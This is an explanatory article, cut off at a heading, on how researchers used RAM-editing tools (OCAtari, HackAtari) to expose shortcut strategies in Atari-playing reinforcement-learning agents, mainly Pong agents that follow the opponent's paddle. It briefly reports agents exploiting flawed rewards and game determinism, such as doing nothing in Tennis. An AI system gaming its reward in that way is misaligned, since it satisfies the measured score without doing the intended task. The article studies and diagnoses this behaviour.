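# Shortcut strategies in Atari-playing agents, exposed by editing the games' memory

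## Background: how agents learn Atari games and why a high score can mislead

Atari-playing agents are programs that learn the games of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, by playing them repeatedly. They belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, and researchers have used their scores to measure progress in that field since the early 2010s. Many agents now outscore people, but a high score does not show how an agent achieves it. An agent may rely on a cue that merely happens to accompany success, and fail when the cue no longer does. Since 2023, researchers have had tools (OCAtari and HackAtari) that read and overwrite the emulated console's memory, so they can change one thing in a game and see whether a trained agent still plays well. In the best-known case, Pong agents that easily beat the computer opponent turned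 out to position their paddle by following the opponent's paddle rather than the ball.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation, which in an Atari game is usually a picture of the screen. It then chooses an action, meaning a joystick position with or without the button pressed. The game advances and returns a reward, a number that usually equals the change in the score. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the reward the agent collects.

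Because an action may pay off only much later, the quantity to maximize is a sum over the future. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

R(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

up to the end of the game. Here r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a point scored a hundred steps from now counts for about 37% of a point scored at once. The reward is the only measure of success in this process, and it contains nothing about which objects on the screen a good player ought to watch.

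A policy for Atari must also handle far more screens than any training run can visit. As Plaat explains in *Learning to Play* (2020), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, a program can store a table of every position in a small game, but Atari has far too many possible images for that. A neural network is used instead. It has far fewer adjustable weights than there are possible screens, so what it learns from the screens in its training also determines how it responds to new ones.

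Three training algorithms recur in the experiments on altered games:

- DQN (deep Q-network), which Mnih and colleagues introduced, trains a network to estimate the future reward that each action will bring, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, adjusts the policy directly and removes the incentive to move it far from the old one in a single update.
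- IMPALA, from Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, runs many copies of the agent in parallel and sends their games to a central learner, which corrects for the copies' slightly outdated policies.

In their usual form, none of the three starts with a built-in representation of a ball or a paddle. The network has to learn such representations from pixels, if it learns them at all.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

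Nearly all of this work uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a research interface to emulated Atari games. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built it on an open-source emulator and described it in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. The console has a 160-by-210-pixel screen with 128 colours, a joystick that allows 18 distinct actions, and 128 bytes of working memory, few enough for a researcher to search for the one that stores a paddle's height. Bellemare and colleagues valued the games partly because commercial developers had made them for human players, so no AI researcher could have shaped the test to suit a favoured method.

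In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) still describe the Atari environment as the most-used benchmark in reinforcement learning. They add that it is far from solved, despite superhuman overall scores, because agents often get high scores by using shortcuts.

The usual setup goes back to Mnih and colleagues. They turned each frame grey, shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels, and gave the network the last four frames as one stack, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. They also used frame skipping, which means the agent chooses an action only on every fourth frame and the emulator repeats that action in between. In Space Invaders, a skip of four made the blinking lasers invisible to the agent, so the team used a skip of three for that game.

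The original console had no source of randomness, and in the first versions of the ALE the same sequence of joystick moves always produced the same game. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) showed that a program could score well just by exploiting this predictability. Their test program, the Brute, searches for a rewarding sequence of actions and mostly replays the best one it has found. In Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, about twice DQN's 3,501. The team then introduced "sticky actions", which have since become standard. At every time step, there is a 25% chance that the emulator repeats the previous action instead of taking the new one. With this change, the Brute's average fell to 308 points, while DQN's fell only to 3,123.

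Training commonly lasts 200 million frames, which Machado and colleagues estimate is roughly 38 days of continuous play. The agent then plays more episodes of the same game, and researchers report its average score across them.

Testing an agent on the same game it trained on would look odd in most of machine learning. Bellemare and colleagues noted that it is poor practice to train and evaluate on the same data, and they proposed tuning a method on a few games and then trying it on unseen ones. They used five games for tuning and fifty for testing. This split guards against a method that suits only certain games, but on each of the fifty test games an agent still learned for 5,000 episodes and then earned its score on 500 more episodes of the same game.

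### Pong and the human-normalized score

Pong is table tennis reduced to two paddles and a ball. The agent moves one paddle up and down, and a built-in computer opponent moves the other. Whoever misses the ball loses the point, and the first side to reach 21 wins. The agent gets a reward of +1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses, so its score for a full game ranges from −21 to +21.

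The opponent in Pong follows a fixed rule, moving down if the ball is below its paddle and up if the ball is above. This makes it a decent but beatable player. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that it catches flat returns easily, so to win a point an agent usually has to send the ball off steeply by hitting it with the edge of its paddle. Atari's version is also more complicated than the Pong clones that researchers write themselves. Bellemare and colleagues found that predicting the player's own paddle exactly requires knowing the last 18 actions. Learning algorithms still master the game quickly, and researchers have long used it as one of the easy ones.

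Raw scores do not compare across games, since a good result is 20 in Pong and many thousands in Asterix. Researchers therefore rescale them:

human-normalized score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A human-normalized score is 0 for random play and 1 for the reference human, though some papers multiply it by 100. In the 2024 Pong tests by Delfosse and colleagues, random play scored −20.7, the reference human 14.6, and a PPO agent with sticky actions 16.4. The agent's normalized score was therefore (16.4 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7), or about 1.05. Under older settings, PPO scored 20.9, or 1.18 when normalized.

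The result depends a good deal on the choice of human player. Mnih and colleagues reported a Pong score of −3 for an expert after about two hours with the game, and −20.4 for random play. Their DQN agent's score of 20 normalizes to 2.3 times the human level against that expert, but only 1.15 times against the later reference of 14.6. "Superhuman at Pong" can therefore mean a large margin or a small one. Both calculations use only final scores, so two agents that reach 20 by entirely different means get the same result.

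### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a decision rule that works in training because of a correlation that may not hold elsewhere. Shortcut learning is the tendency of trained networks to settle on such rules. For example, suppose nearly every photograph of a cow in an image classifier's training set shows the animal on grass. The classifier can then label the photographs well by detecting grass. It will pass any test drawn from the same collection, but it will mislabel a cow on a beach.

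A flawed reward is another well-known reason Atari scores mislead. In Tennis, for instance, Bellemare and colleagues found that doing nothing outperformed their learning agents, because an agent that never really plays loses no points. Anyone who watches a minute of the game will notice the problem. An agent with a shortcut, by contrast, returns the ball and wins as its designers wanted, at least for as long as the correlation lasts.

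One obvious shortcut in Pong is to track the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. To return the ball, an agent must move its own paddle to the height at which the ball will arrive. The opponent's paddle also follows the ball's height, so the agent can get roughly the same information from either the small ball or the larger paddle. Reward alone does not push training toward using the ball rather than the paddle.

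Researchers usually look for shortcuts with an importance map, which marks the parts of the screen that most influence a network's decision. A common way to make one is to blur a small patch of the screen, measure how much the network's output changes, and repeat across the whole image. The patches that change the output most appear brightest. Such a map can expose a crude shortcut, as when a classifier's map is bright over the grass and dark over the cow.

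An importance map helps much less in a game where several objects matter. Delfosse and colleagues stress that these maps show which input elements matter but not why. If a map for a Pong agent highlights the ball and both paddles, a viewer will probably conclude that the agent tracks the ball, watches the opponent and positions itself accordingly. The same map fits an agent that aims using the opponent's paddle and uses the ball only for minor adjustments. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, warn that such maps lead observers to the more flattering interpretation.

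### Why the training game cannot settle it

One Pong agent might move its paddle towards the ball's height, while another moves its paddle towards the height of the opponent's paddle. As long as the two heights agree closely enough, both agents choose nearly the same actions on nearly every frame, return the same balls and collect the same rewards. Their scores therefore match, however many episodes they play. Training doesn't favour either strategy, because it uses those same rewards.

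Sticky actions do not help here. They ruin a memorized sequence by disturbing the timing of the agent's moves, but the opponent's paddle still follows the ball. That may be why the weakness could survive a change meant to catch brittle agents.

A researcher can tell the two agents apart by making the ball and the opponent's paddle differ in height. If the researcher freezes the opponent's paddle while the ball flies towards the agent, the ball-follower plays on as before and the paddle-follower moves to the wrong place. The change has to be controlled, meaning that it alters one thing and the intended skill is still enough to play well. A faster ball or a smaller paddle would also lower an agent's score, but the drop would be little evidence of a shortcut, since a player who had learned the intended skill might do worse too.

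Delfosse and colleagues build their 2025 tests on this point. Earlier researchers had mostly tested trained agents on harder versions of their games, where people struggle too. The 2025 tests mainly use simplifications, which are altered games where human players score at least as well as before. If an agent fails at a game that people find no harder, difficulty cannot explain the failure. The agent may instead have learned something other than the intended skill, a problem that AI safety researchers call goal misgeneralization.

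Even then, another explanation is possible. A network trained only on screens with two paddles may falter on a screen with one simply because the picture is unfamiliar, whatever cue it relied on before. Changing how an object moves but not how it looks is a fairer test, because each individual frame stays closer to those from training. Some doubt remains because breaking a correlation means showing the network a combination it has rarely or never seen, so every test for a shortcut also partly tests how the network handles novelty.

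## Reading and overwriting the games' memory: AtariARI, OCAtari and HackAtari (2019–2024)

To freeze Pong's opponent while the ball is in flight, a researcher has to alter the behavior of a commercial program from the 1970s. The ALE runs such games as compiled machine code. Their source code is proprietary, as Delfosse and colleagues (2025) explain, so researchers can't rewrite the opponent's rule and rebuild the game. The console's working memory, or RAM, is easier to access. The emulator has to simulate all 128 bytes of it, and the ALE lets another program read or overwrite any byte while the game runs.

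The design of the console makes those bytes unusually informative. SpiceWare (2019), in *ram bits info for atari 2600 games*, explained on an Atari enthusiasts' forum that the hardware has no registers for the coordinates of moving objects. The video chip draws the picture one line at a time, and the game's program must track each object's position and trigger the chip at the right moment. Games therefore keep the positions in RAM. Pong's 128 bytes, for example, must include a number for the height of the ball.

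The location of a given value in memory differs from game to game. Programmers arranged the console's 128 bytes to suit each game and followed no common standard, so a map of Pong's memory doesn't apply to Freeway. Gymnasium, the library researchers commonly use to run Atari games, includes versions in which the agent observes the raw memory instead of the screen. An agent can train on these bytes without labels, but a researcher who wants to change one thing in the game needs to know what each byte means.

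### From labelled bytes to lists of objects

In 2019, Ankesh Anand and colleagues supplied labels for a set of games with a tool called AtariARI. They took the memory locations from the games' code, which hobbyists had disassembled, or translated from machine code back into readable instructions. AtariARI wraps around the game and adds a dictionary of named values to the information the game returns after every step. The software directory Ecosyste.ms reproduces an example for Ms. Pac-Man with 17 entries. Twelve are the horizontal and vertical positions of the player, the fruit and the four ghosts, and the rest include the player's direction, the number of dots eaten and the lives left.

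Anand's team wanted to grade neural networks that learn to summarize screens without labels, not to alter the games. They took the correct answers from RAM. If a simple linear classifier can recover a ghost's position from a network's output, the network has captured that position.

A dictionary of coordinates doesn't fully describe the scene. Only its names link a ghost's horizontal position to its vertical one, and it doesn't include the ghost's size. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) turns the bytes into lists of objects. Each object has a category (such as "Pacman"), a position, a width and height, and a colour. Some also have an orientation, like the player in Skiing, or a value, like an oxygen bar. OCAtari's documentation page *RAM extraction mode* specifies that each object also stores its position at the previous step, so its speed can be calculated by subtraction.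 A Pong screen becomes two paddles and a ball, plus the scores if the researcher wants them.

The labelling took a lot of work, and coverage grew gradually. In a 2024 copy of the project's repository, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues list 45 games, four of them still in progress and two without RAM support. The OCAtari source code now lists 57. OCAtari can also present the same game as full-colour images, as the usual stack of four 84-by-84 grey frames, or as a table with four numbers per object. A researcher can therefore train a pixel-based agent and an object-centric agent on the same game and later test both on the same variant.

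### Two ways of finding the objects

OCAtari has two methods for producing its lists of objects. The vision extraction mode uses hand-written rules for each game to pick out objects on the screen by features such as colour. The RAM extraction mode instead calculates the list from the bytes in the game's memory.

The team needed the screen-based method partly to build the memory-based one. To find the byte that stores a paddle's height, a researcher can record the paddle's position on the screen over many frames and compute how closely each of the 128 bytes correlates with it. The researcher then changes each of the few bytes that correlate closely and watches whether the paddle moves. OCAtari (2023) includes scripts for both steps, listed in its documentation as "Find Correlation" and "Causative RAM".

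Once the map exists, reading RAM is much the better method for training. *OCAtari* puts it at about 50 times the speed of the vision mode. At one decision every four frames, a standard run of 200 million frames needs 50 million object lists, so the difference matters a great deal. To check accuracy, the team used the vision mode as the reference and computed an F1 score for the RAM mode:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

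Precision is the share of the RAM mode's objects that the vision mode also found, and recall is the share of the vision mode's objects that the RAM mode also found. If each mode lists ten objects and nine of them match, precision, recall and F1 are all 90%. The reported average is about 90–91%.

That figure measures agreement between two imperfect methods, and part of the remaining tenth may not be error. Many Atari games draw some objects only on alternate frames, which is why Space Invaders' lasers could vanish under frame skipping. On a frame without the laser, the vision mode cannot detect it, although its position may still be in RAM. This rarely matters in Pong, which has three moving objects, but it matters more in crowded games, where an agent with access to RAM may receive objects that a person watching the screen cannot see at that moment.

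The lists also leave out the background. *OCAtari* treats this as harmless in Pong, because an agent can learn where the walls are from how the ball bounces and the paddle stops. In Ms. Pac-Man, the background is the maze, and an agent that receives only the positions of ghosts and pills may have trouble working out which paths are open. For such games, the framework also provides the rendered screen.

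### From reading to writing

Going from reading memory to changing it is a small technical step. The abstract of *OCAtari* already offers RAM manipulation as a way to set up particular situations, and in the source code a single function passes a memory position and a new value to the emulator. In *HackAtari*, the same group (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) used that function to build a collection of ready-made game variants.

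Their simplest example is Freeway, in which the player steers a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. Memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and writing 0 into all of them turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 govern the cars' movement, and writing the same number into all of them makes the cars move in line at one speed, instead of at a different speed in each lane.

In Pong, two memory cells, 21 and 50, track the height of the opponent's paddle, so a search for correlations finds both. Writing a new value into cell 21 moves the paddle, but writing one into cell 50 changes nothing on the screen, because the game never uses that value and replaces it at the next step. Recording the memory without editing it would not have distinguished the two cells, just as ordinary games cannot distinguish an agent that follows the ball from one that follows the opponent's paddle.

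A map that is good enough for reading may therefore be useless for editing. OCAtari could report the opponent's position correctly from either cell, but a variant that wrote to cell 50 would play exactly like the original game. An agent would score as well on it as before, and a careless researcher might take that as evidence of robustness.

### Building LazyEnemy

In the LazyEnemy variant, the opponent stands still from the moment it returns the ball until the agent hits the ball back. No single byte switches this behaviour on. The variant needs a small program that runs alongside the game, checks which way the ball is flying and corrects cell 21 accordingly. The agent's paddle is on the right, so the ball is approaching the agent whenever its horizontal position increases:

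```
after every frame:
    x = horizontal position of the ball
    if x > previous_x:               # ball is flying towards the agent
        cell 21 = held_height        # put the opponent back
    else:                            # ball is flying towards the opponent
        held_height = cell 21        # note where the opponent is
    previous_x = x
```

While the ball moves towards the opponent, the program only records the height of the opponent's paddle. The last height it records is where the paddle hit the ball. Once the ball turns round, the program writes that height back on every frame.

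Suppose the opponent returns the ball at height 100 and the ball will reach the agent's side at height 140. In the original game, the opponent's paddle drifts towards 140 along with the ball, so an agent can find the right height by copying the paddle. In LazyEnemy, the opponent's rule still moves the paddle towards the ball, but the next correction undoes each move, so the paddle stays at about 100. An agent that copies the opponent's height therefore goes to about 100 and misses, while an agent that follows the ball goes to 140 and returns it.

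LazyEnemy is a good candidate for a simplification because it makes no part of the agent's own task harder. The ball moves as before and both paddles look the same, but the opponent starts its next return from wherever it stopped, which is usually a worse position than it would otherwise have reached.

The pseudocode follows the 2024 description, in which the program compares the ball's position at two successive steps. Delfosse and colleagues describe a neater version in their 2025 paper. It reads the cell that controls the ball's horizontal speed and, when the value is positive, restores the opponent's height from the previous step. The effect is the same because that height was itself a restored value. Reading the speed directly also avoids a possible error after a point, when the ball reappears in the middle of the court and a comparison of positions could register this jump as ordinary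 movement.

The timing of the correction also matters because of frame skipping. If the correction ran only once per action, the opponent's paddle could move towards the ball for several frames before the program put it back, and an agent might still get some information from these small movements.

### Hiding the opponent

NoEnemy removes the cue instead of breaking its link with the ball. The opponent's paddle is hidden, but it still moves and returns shots. HackAtari's developers call the variant "hidden_enemy" on the *Modifications* documentation page and describe it as a change to object detection. The game runs unaltered, with no RAM edit to stop the paddle from being drawn. The software leaves the opponent out of the objects it passes on, so an object-centric agent no longer receives that paddle's position.

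For the same reason, the developers warn that the option does not work with the default image input for DQN agents. Those agents get their grey frames straight from the emulator's screen, where the paddle is still visible. Running NoEnemy on a pixel-based agent also requires covering the paddle in the image, for instance by painting it the background colour before the frame reaches the network. HackAtari has a general tool for replacing one pixel colour with another in any game, but it is slow, and Delfosse and colleagues recommend it for testing agents but not for training them.

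Results on NoEnemy are also harder to interpret than results on LazyEnemy, because they can depend on what replaces the missing paddle in the agent's input. An object-centric network usually takes an input of fixed size, so the opponent's slot still has to contain a number. If that number is zero, a policy that copies the opponent's height will act as if the paddle were at the edge of the screen. The resulting failure would still show that the policy uses the opponent's position, but not how heavily, since even a slight dependence could make the agent fail when the value is so extreme.

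HackAtari has since added other ways to break the correlation between the opponent's position and the ball's. One randomly disturbs the opponent's movement. Another makes the opponent move in parallel with the agent's paddle, so an agent that follows the opponent is in effect following itself. The 2024 release also let the ball drift up, down, left or right, but this tests something different, because the opponent follows a drifting ball as readily as a straight one and their positions stay correlated.

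### Changes at every step, at reset and to the reward

HackAtari extends OCAtari and replaces the ordinary game environment, so the agent's code can stay the same. Delfosse and colleagues divide the functions behind their variants into three kinds, according to what each function changes and when.

Most variants overwrite memory at every step, because the game keeps recalculating its own values. LazyEnemy works this way, as does a version of the submarine game Seaquest with unlimited oxygen. Other variants overwrite memory only at reset, when a new game begins or the player loses a life. They can start Kangaroo's heroine on a random floor or load a different Ms. Pac-Man maze, after which the game runs normally.

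The third kind of change replaces the reward and leaves the game alone. In the original Skiing, the agent gets a combined score for time and missed gates only at the end of a run, which makes the game very hard to learn. Memory cell 107 counts the gates down from 32, and a reward function of a few lines can give the agent 100 points each time the number changes. The team also had ChatGPT 3.5 write a reward function for Seaquest, where the original game gives points for shooting enemies but not for picking up divers. The new function gave 0.1 for reaching a diver and 0.05 for destroying an enemy. Such changes are useful mainly in training, because an agent that no longer learns will play the same way under a new reward and only its score will differ.

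Researchers can combine changes, for example by making the cars black and having them drive in line. RAM edits add almost no running time, so training on a variant is about as fast as training on the original.

The collection grew quickly. The 2024 paper reports 50 variations on 16 games, although its overview table lists 19 games. By May 2025 Delfosse and colleagues counted more than 224 variations on more than 33 games, and they had also included the alternative difficulty settings that the ALE already offered. The current documentation covers 36 games. These totals are a rough measure, since they depend on whether a boxer in five colours counts as one variation or five. For studying shortcuts, the useful additions are those that change how objects behave, such as the new Pong opponents.

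### What RAM edits cannot reach

A cartridge holds the game's program and fixed data in read-only memory, while RAM holds only what changes during play. An edit can change only what is in RAM. Ms. Pac-Man's maze layouts, for example, are not in RAM, so OCAtari cannot read them there and HackAtari cannot redraw them. The variants with another maze change which level the game loads, so they can use only the few levels that the original programmers made.

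Kangaroo's ladders also seem to be impossible to move by editing memory. HackAtari can remove the monkeys and coconuts, start the player on another floor or load any of the game's three levels, but none of its options moves a ladder, which would help test whether an agent has memorized a route to the top. Memory edits can't change the rule that controls the opponent in Pong either, and LazyEnemy only cancels the rule's effect frame by frame. Testing an agent on freely chosen layouts or rules requires a new version of the game, such as the one in JAXAtari's *Pong Environment*, where the ball's speed and the length of the opponent's step are named constants.

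Side effects are a more awkward problem, because they can pass unnoticed. Other parts of a game's program may rely on the value that an edit overwrites. HackAtari's developers record several cases. When they disable all enemies in Seaquest, stray projectiles can still sometimes appear and kill the player, and they have found no fix. In River Raid, an option straightens the river, but objects still appear where they would have been on the winding one, so some can be impossible to reach. The entry for removing the birds in Frostbite reads "Removes all birds (and fishes?)". The fish are worth points, so if they disappear too, an agent's score may fall for reasons unrelated to its skill.

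Other variants change more than their names suggest. The "no danger" option for Space Invaders stops the enemies from firing but also removes the player's shields. The 2024 paper describes River Raid's "no fuel" option in one place as giving the player a permanently full tank and in another as removing the fuel deposits. A full tank would make the game easier, but removing the deposits would make it much harder if the tank still drains, and a drop in an agent's score would then not indicate a shortcut.

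A person can play any variant in HackAtari, which is the most direct way to catch such faults. Delfosse and colleagues also trained new agents on the variants to check that the edits hadn't made a game impossible to complete. If a new agent improves steadily, the variant is at least playable, but a lack of progress doesn't prove that it is unplayable. For example, new PPO agents made no progress on Seaquest without enemies, which the team attributed to scarce rewards, since an agent with nothing to shoot scores only after rescuing six divers.

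## The discovery that Pong agents follow the opponent's paddle (2024)

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the Pong shortcut while trying to build agents whose decisions a person could read. They released the first version of their concept-bottleneck paper in January 2024 and later presented it at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. They tested their agents on nine Atari games, including Pong. When they read the Pong agent's decisions, the agent seemed to be positioning its paddle based on where the opponent's paddle was.

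### A readable policy

That agent was a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a move. The team first trained a small neural network on lists of objects, then fitted the tree to imitate it. Each test uses a quantity that a person can name, such as the vertical distance between two objects, so a reader can trace how a given screen leads to a move.

The team followed the path for one Pong screen and concluded that the agent was acting on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignoring the ball. This was odd because a good player has no general reason to stay level with the opponent. The team then examined the opponent's movement and found that the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay.

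The path is weaker evidence than their wording suggests. In the conference version, Delfosse and colleagues show six tests leading to the move "up". Four compare the agent's paddle with the ball, one checks the agent's own position, and only one compares the two paddles. If positive distances mean that the agent's paddle is the lower object, which fits the move, this last test checks whether it is more than 8 pixels below the opponent's. If the four ball tests all refer to the same frame, they reduce to the strictest one, which requires the ball to be more than 72 pixels above the agent's paddle. An agent that followed the ball would also move up then. The path gave the team good reason to be suspicious, but they needed altered games to find out which object the agent depended on.

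### Why training settles on the paddle

To measure how closely the opponent follows the ball, the team let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every tenth frame. Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two quantities fit a rising straight line perfectly, was 0.996. Spearman's coefficient, which compares only the rank order of the values, was 0.995. Kendall's was 0.964, which means that, leaving ties aside, in about 98% of pairs of recorded moments the opponent's paddle was higher when the ball was higher.

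A correlation of 0.996 is easier to judge in pixels. For someone who predicts the ball's height from the opponent's with the best straight line, the typical error is

σ · √(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the ball's height and r is Pearson's correlation. According to Delfosse and colleagues, the agent's paddle can take vertical positions from 34 to 190, a range of 156 pixels. If the ball spreads evenly over the same range, σ is 156/√12, or about 45 pixels, and the typical error is 45 × 0.089, or about 4 pixels. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it reaches 8 pixels to either side of its centre. An agent could therefore return most shots without using the ball's height at all.

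These correlations come from random play, in which the agent loses nearly every point. They are probably lower in a good agent's games, because a good agent wins points by sending the ball where the opponent can't reach it in time. But the gap between the ball and the opponent's paddle opens while the ball is moving towards the opponent. The agent has to decide where to go when the ball is coming back, and the ball starts out level with the opponent's paddle then because the opponent has just hit it.

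Delfosse and colleagues suggest a second cause. The ball flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be a more reliable cue. This makes good sense for pixel-based agents but explains less about the decision tree, which received its object positions from the console's memory through OCAtari. The memory may hold the ball's position even on frames where the game doesn't draw it, so flicker is unlikely to be the whole cause.

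The reward is the same under either strategy, so it doesn't correct the habit. Points are also rare at the start of training. Winning shots come off the paddle's edges, which are only 3 pixels each, and the opponent catches about 22% of the shots hit there. The team estimates the chance of a winning shot at (6/156) × 0.78, or 3%, so an agent playing at random needs about 33 attempts to score. At roughly 60 steps per attempt, that is about 2,000 steps. The average in the team's experiment was 2,230.

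The team also tried a reward that distinguishes the two strategies, giving an object-centric agent a bonus for keeping its paddle close to the ball's height. At the start of training, winning shots came about every 820 steps, 2.7 times as often as without the bonus, and agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent. The object-centric agents could therefore learn to follow the ball, but the ordinary reward did not require it.

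### The two rules on the same screen

The following example shows why ordinary play can't reveal which strategy an agent uses. Suppose an agent moves up if its paddle is more than 8 pixels below a target, down if it is more than 8 pixels above, and otherwise stays put. The target is the ball under the ball rule and the opponent's paddle under the opponent rule. Each position is the distance in pixels from the top of the screen to an object's centre, so a larger number is lower down. In both cases below, the ball is flying towards the agent.

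| Game | Ball | Opponent | Agent | Ball rule | Opponent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Pong | 100 | 103 | 130 | 130 − 100 = 30: up | 130 − 103 = 27: up |
| LazyEnemy | 100 | 150 | 130 | 130 − 100 = 30: up | 130 − 150 = −20: down |

In original Pong, the opponent is 3 pixels behind the ball and both rules move the paddle up. With the ball and the opponent there, the rules would disagree at only about six of the 156 possible positions of the agent's paddle. Even at those positions, one rule would move the paddle slightly while the other kept it still.

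In a LazyEnemy example, the opponent hits the ball at vertical position 150 and then stands still. The ball has climbed to 100 and will reach the agent's side at 90. An agent that follows the ball moves its paddle up to meet it, while one that follows the opponent moves its paddle down until it is within 8 pixels of the opponent's. The paddle stops at 142, where it covers positions 134 to 150, and the ball passes 44 pixels above its upper edge.

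### The scores when the opponent disappears

Delfosse and colleagues tested pixel-based and object-centric agents that they had trained with PPO on the original Pong only. They trained each kind from three random seeds for 20 million frames, which is a tenth of the customary amount but was enough for Pong. In the original game, the object-centric decision trees averaged 17.2 points, slightly more than the pixel-based agents' 16.4.

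On NoEnemy, both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play. The paper shows the scores in a bar chart without exact numbers, but random play in Pong averages −20.7, so the pixel-based agents dropped about 37 points on a 42-point scale.

Three seeds are enough to establish a difference this large, though they would be too few for a small one. No agent can score below −21, so with an average close to −20.7, none of the three can have learned to play by following the ball.

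DQN agents failed in a similar way. The appendix gives no scores for them, but the team describes one that completely outplayed its opponent in the original game and couldn't return the ball once the opponent was hidden. That agent had relied on the opponent's position to place its own paddle. If it had used the position only to aim its shots, it would have won fewer points with the opponent hidden but still kept the rally going.

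The team also ran LazyEnemy, but the paper gives no numerical scores for that variant either and doesn't describe its result separately from NoEnemy's. The group published PPO's scores on LazyEnemy in June 2024, with HackAtari.

### What the importance maps had suggested

Before these tests, the team had inspected their PPO and DQN agents with the usual method, importance maps. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as earlier researchers had also found in Pong. This pattern suggests sound play to a viewer, and it appeared even for the DQN agent that couldn't return a ball without seeing its opponent.

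Delfosse and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt both whether such maps faithfully reflect what the network computes and whether they are detailed enough. The Pong result supports the second doubt better than the first. The maps marked the opponent's paddle, and the agents did depend on it. The ball may have mattered too, for example in timing a move. But the maps didn't show how the agents used each object.

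A 2020 review by Atrey and colleagues found that researchers had experimentally tested only 7% of interpretations of such maps (cited in Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

### How attention shifts during training

Beylier and colleagues tried to make importance maps more useful by measuring them repeatedly as an agent learns. Their main method starts from the network's output and passes credit backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. They add up the shares of each object's pixels and average the totals over a fixed set of 50 screens. This gives a profile of the agent's "attention", such as how much goes to the ball and to each paddle. Because the screens stay the same throughout training, a change in the profile must come from a change in the network.

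They applied this to their own Pong game, in which they could control the rewards. The agents learned with A2C, a training algorithm that, like PPO, adjusts the policy directly. In every version of the game, the agents attended first to the displayed scores, then to the ball, then to the opponent's paddle and last to their own paddle. Their scores improved at about the time they began attending to their own paddle.

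This sequence shows how attention develops during training, whereas Delfosse and colleagues' 2024 tests examined agents only after training. It is consistent with a shortcut that forms early, because the network already responds to the opponent's paddle by the time the agent learns to control its own well. But it is equally consistent with a strategy that doesn't rely on the shortcut, because the network attends to the ball even earlier. Beylier and colleagues caution that attention profiles alone can't establish whether a policy uses a feature.

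They therefore paired the profiles with tests of behaviour, which in Pong involved a second ball. In one version of the game this ball was a distraction that earned nothing, and in another the agent was rewarded for hitting it. The team gave 20 trained agents per version 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more attention, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference. Agents trained with the unrewarded ball still gave it some attention and sometimes played it.

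That last result shows that agents can keep attending to a cue after training even when it earns them no reward, and the opponent's paddle in Atari Pong is a far more useful cue than the worthless second ball. But the experiment doesn't show whether these A2C agents would miss the ball if the opponent stood still. The game it used also isn't Atari's Pong, so the correlation of 0.996 may not hold there.

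The study also covered Atari Pong, with ten agents from each of four algorithms, including PPO and DQN. The agents' attention profiles differed by algorithm even when their scores matched. The separation between the groups was 0.80, on a scale from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (completely separate). Agents from some algorithms may therefore rely more on the opponent's paddle than agents from others, a difference that scores from the original game would not show.

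### Whether the picture was simply unfamiliar

One objection to the NoEnemy result is that the pixel-based agents may have failed because a screen with a single paddle was new to them.

This objection is hard to dismiss because a purely visual change can ruin an agent's play. Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks in Breakout, a game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. The change does not affect how the game is played, yet agents trained with DQN or its variant QR-DQN lost nearly all of their score at some points in training. PPO and A2C agents, whose networks gave the bricks much less attention, played about as well as before. The main Pong results also come from agents trained with PPO.

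The object-centric agents also failed on NoEnemy, which is some evidence against the objection. They don't process images, so a strange-looking screen can't have caused their failure. However, the number that replaced the opponent's position may have been an equally strange input.

Delfosse and colleagues also trained an object-centric agent with the opponent removed from its input. It played both original Pong and NoEnemy successfully, so an agent doesn't need to see the opponent's paddle to play well. This result doesn't settle the question of unfamiliar input, because the two games look the same to this agent.

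LazyEnemy addresses the objection more directly. All three objects stay visible, and an object-centric agent receives ordinary values for them, so if agents fail, a missing object can't be the reason. In original Pong, the ball and the opponent are already far apart whenever the agent has played a winning shot. LazyEnemy creates the unfamiliar situation in which they are far apart while the ball is flying towards the agent.

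If the agents follow the opponent, they should also fail in a predictable way. In the worked example, such an agent's paddle ends up at 142, close to the opponent's resting place, every time that situation arises. If the new combination had merely disrupted the network's play, there would be no particular reason to expect the paddle to go there. Recording where the agent's paddle stops, and comparing that with the heights of the ball and the motionless opponent, would therefore distinguish the two explanations better than a score can.

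## Concept-bottleneck agents as a first remedy (2024)

The decision tree that revealed the Pong shortcut was the last stage of a design that Delfosse and colleagues call a Successive Concept Bottleneck Agent, or SCoBot. In a SCoBot, all information about the screen passes through quantities that a person can name, so the team hoped that people could spot and repair bad decision rules. In Pong they did both, but the repair required a person who knew which quantity to remove.

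### Concept bottleneck models

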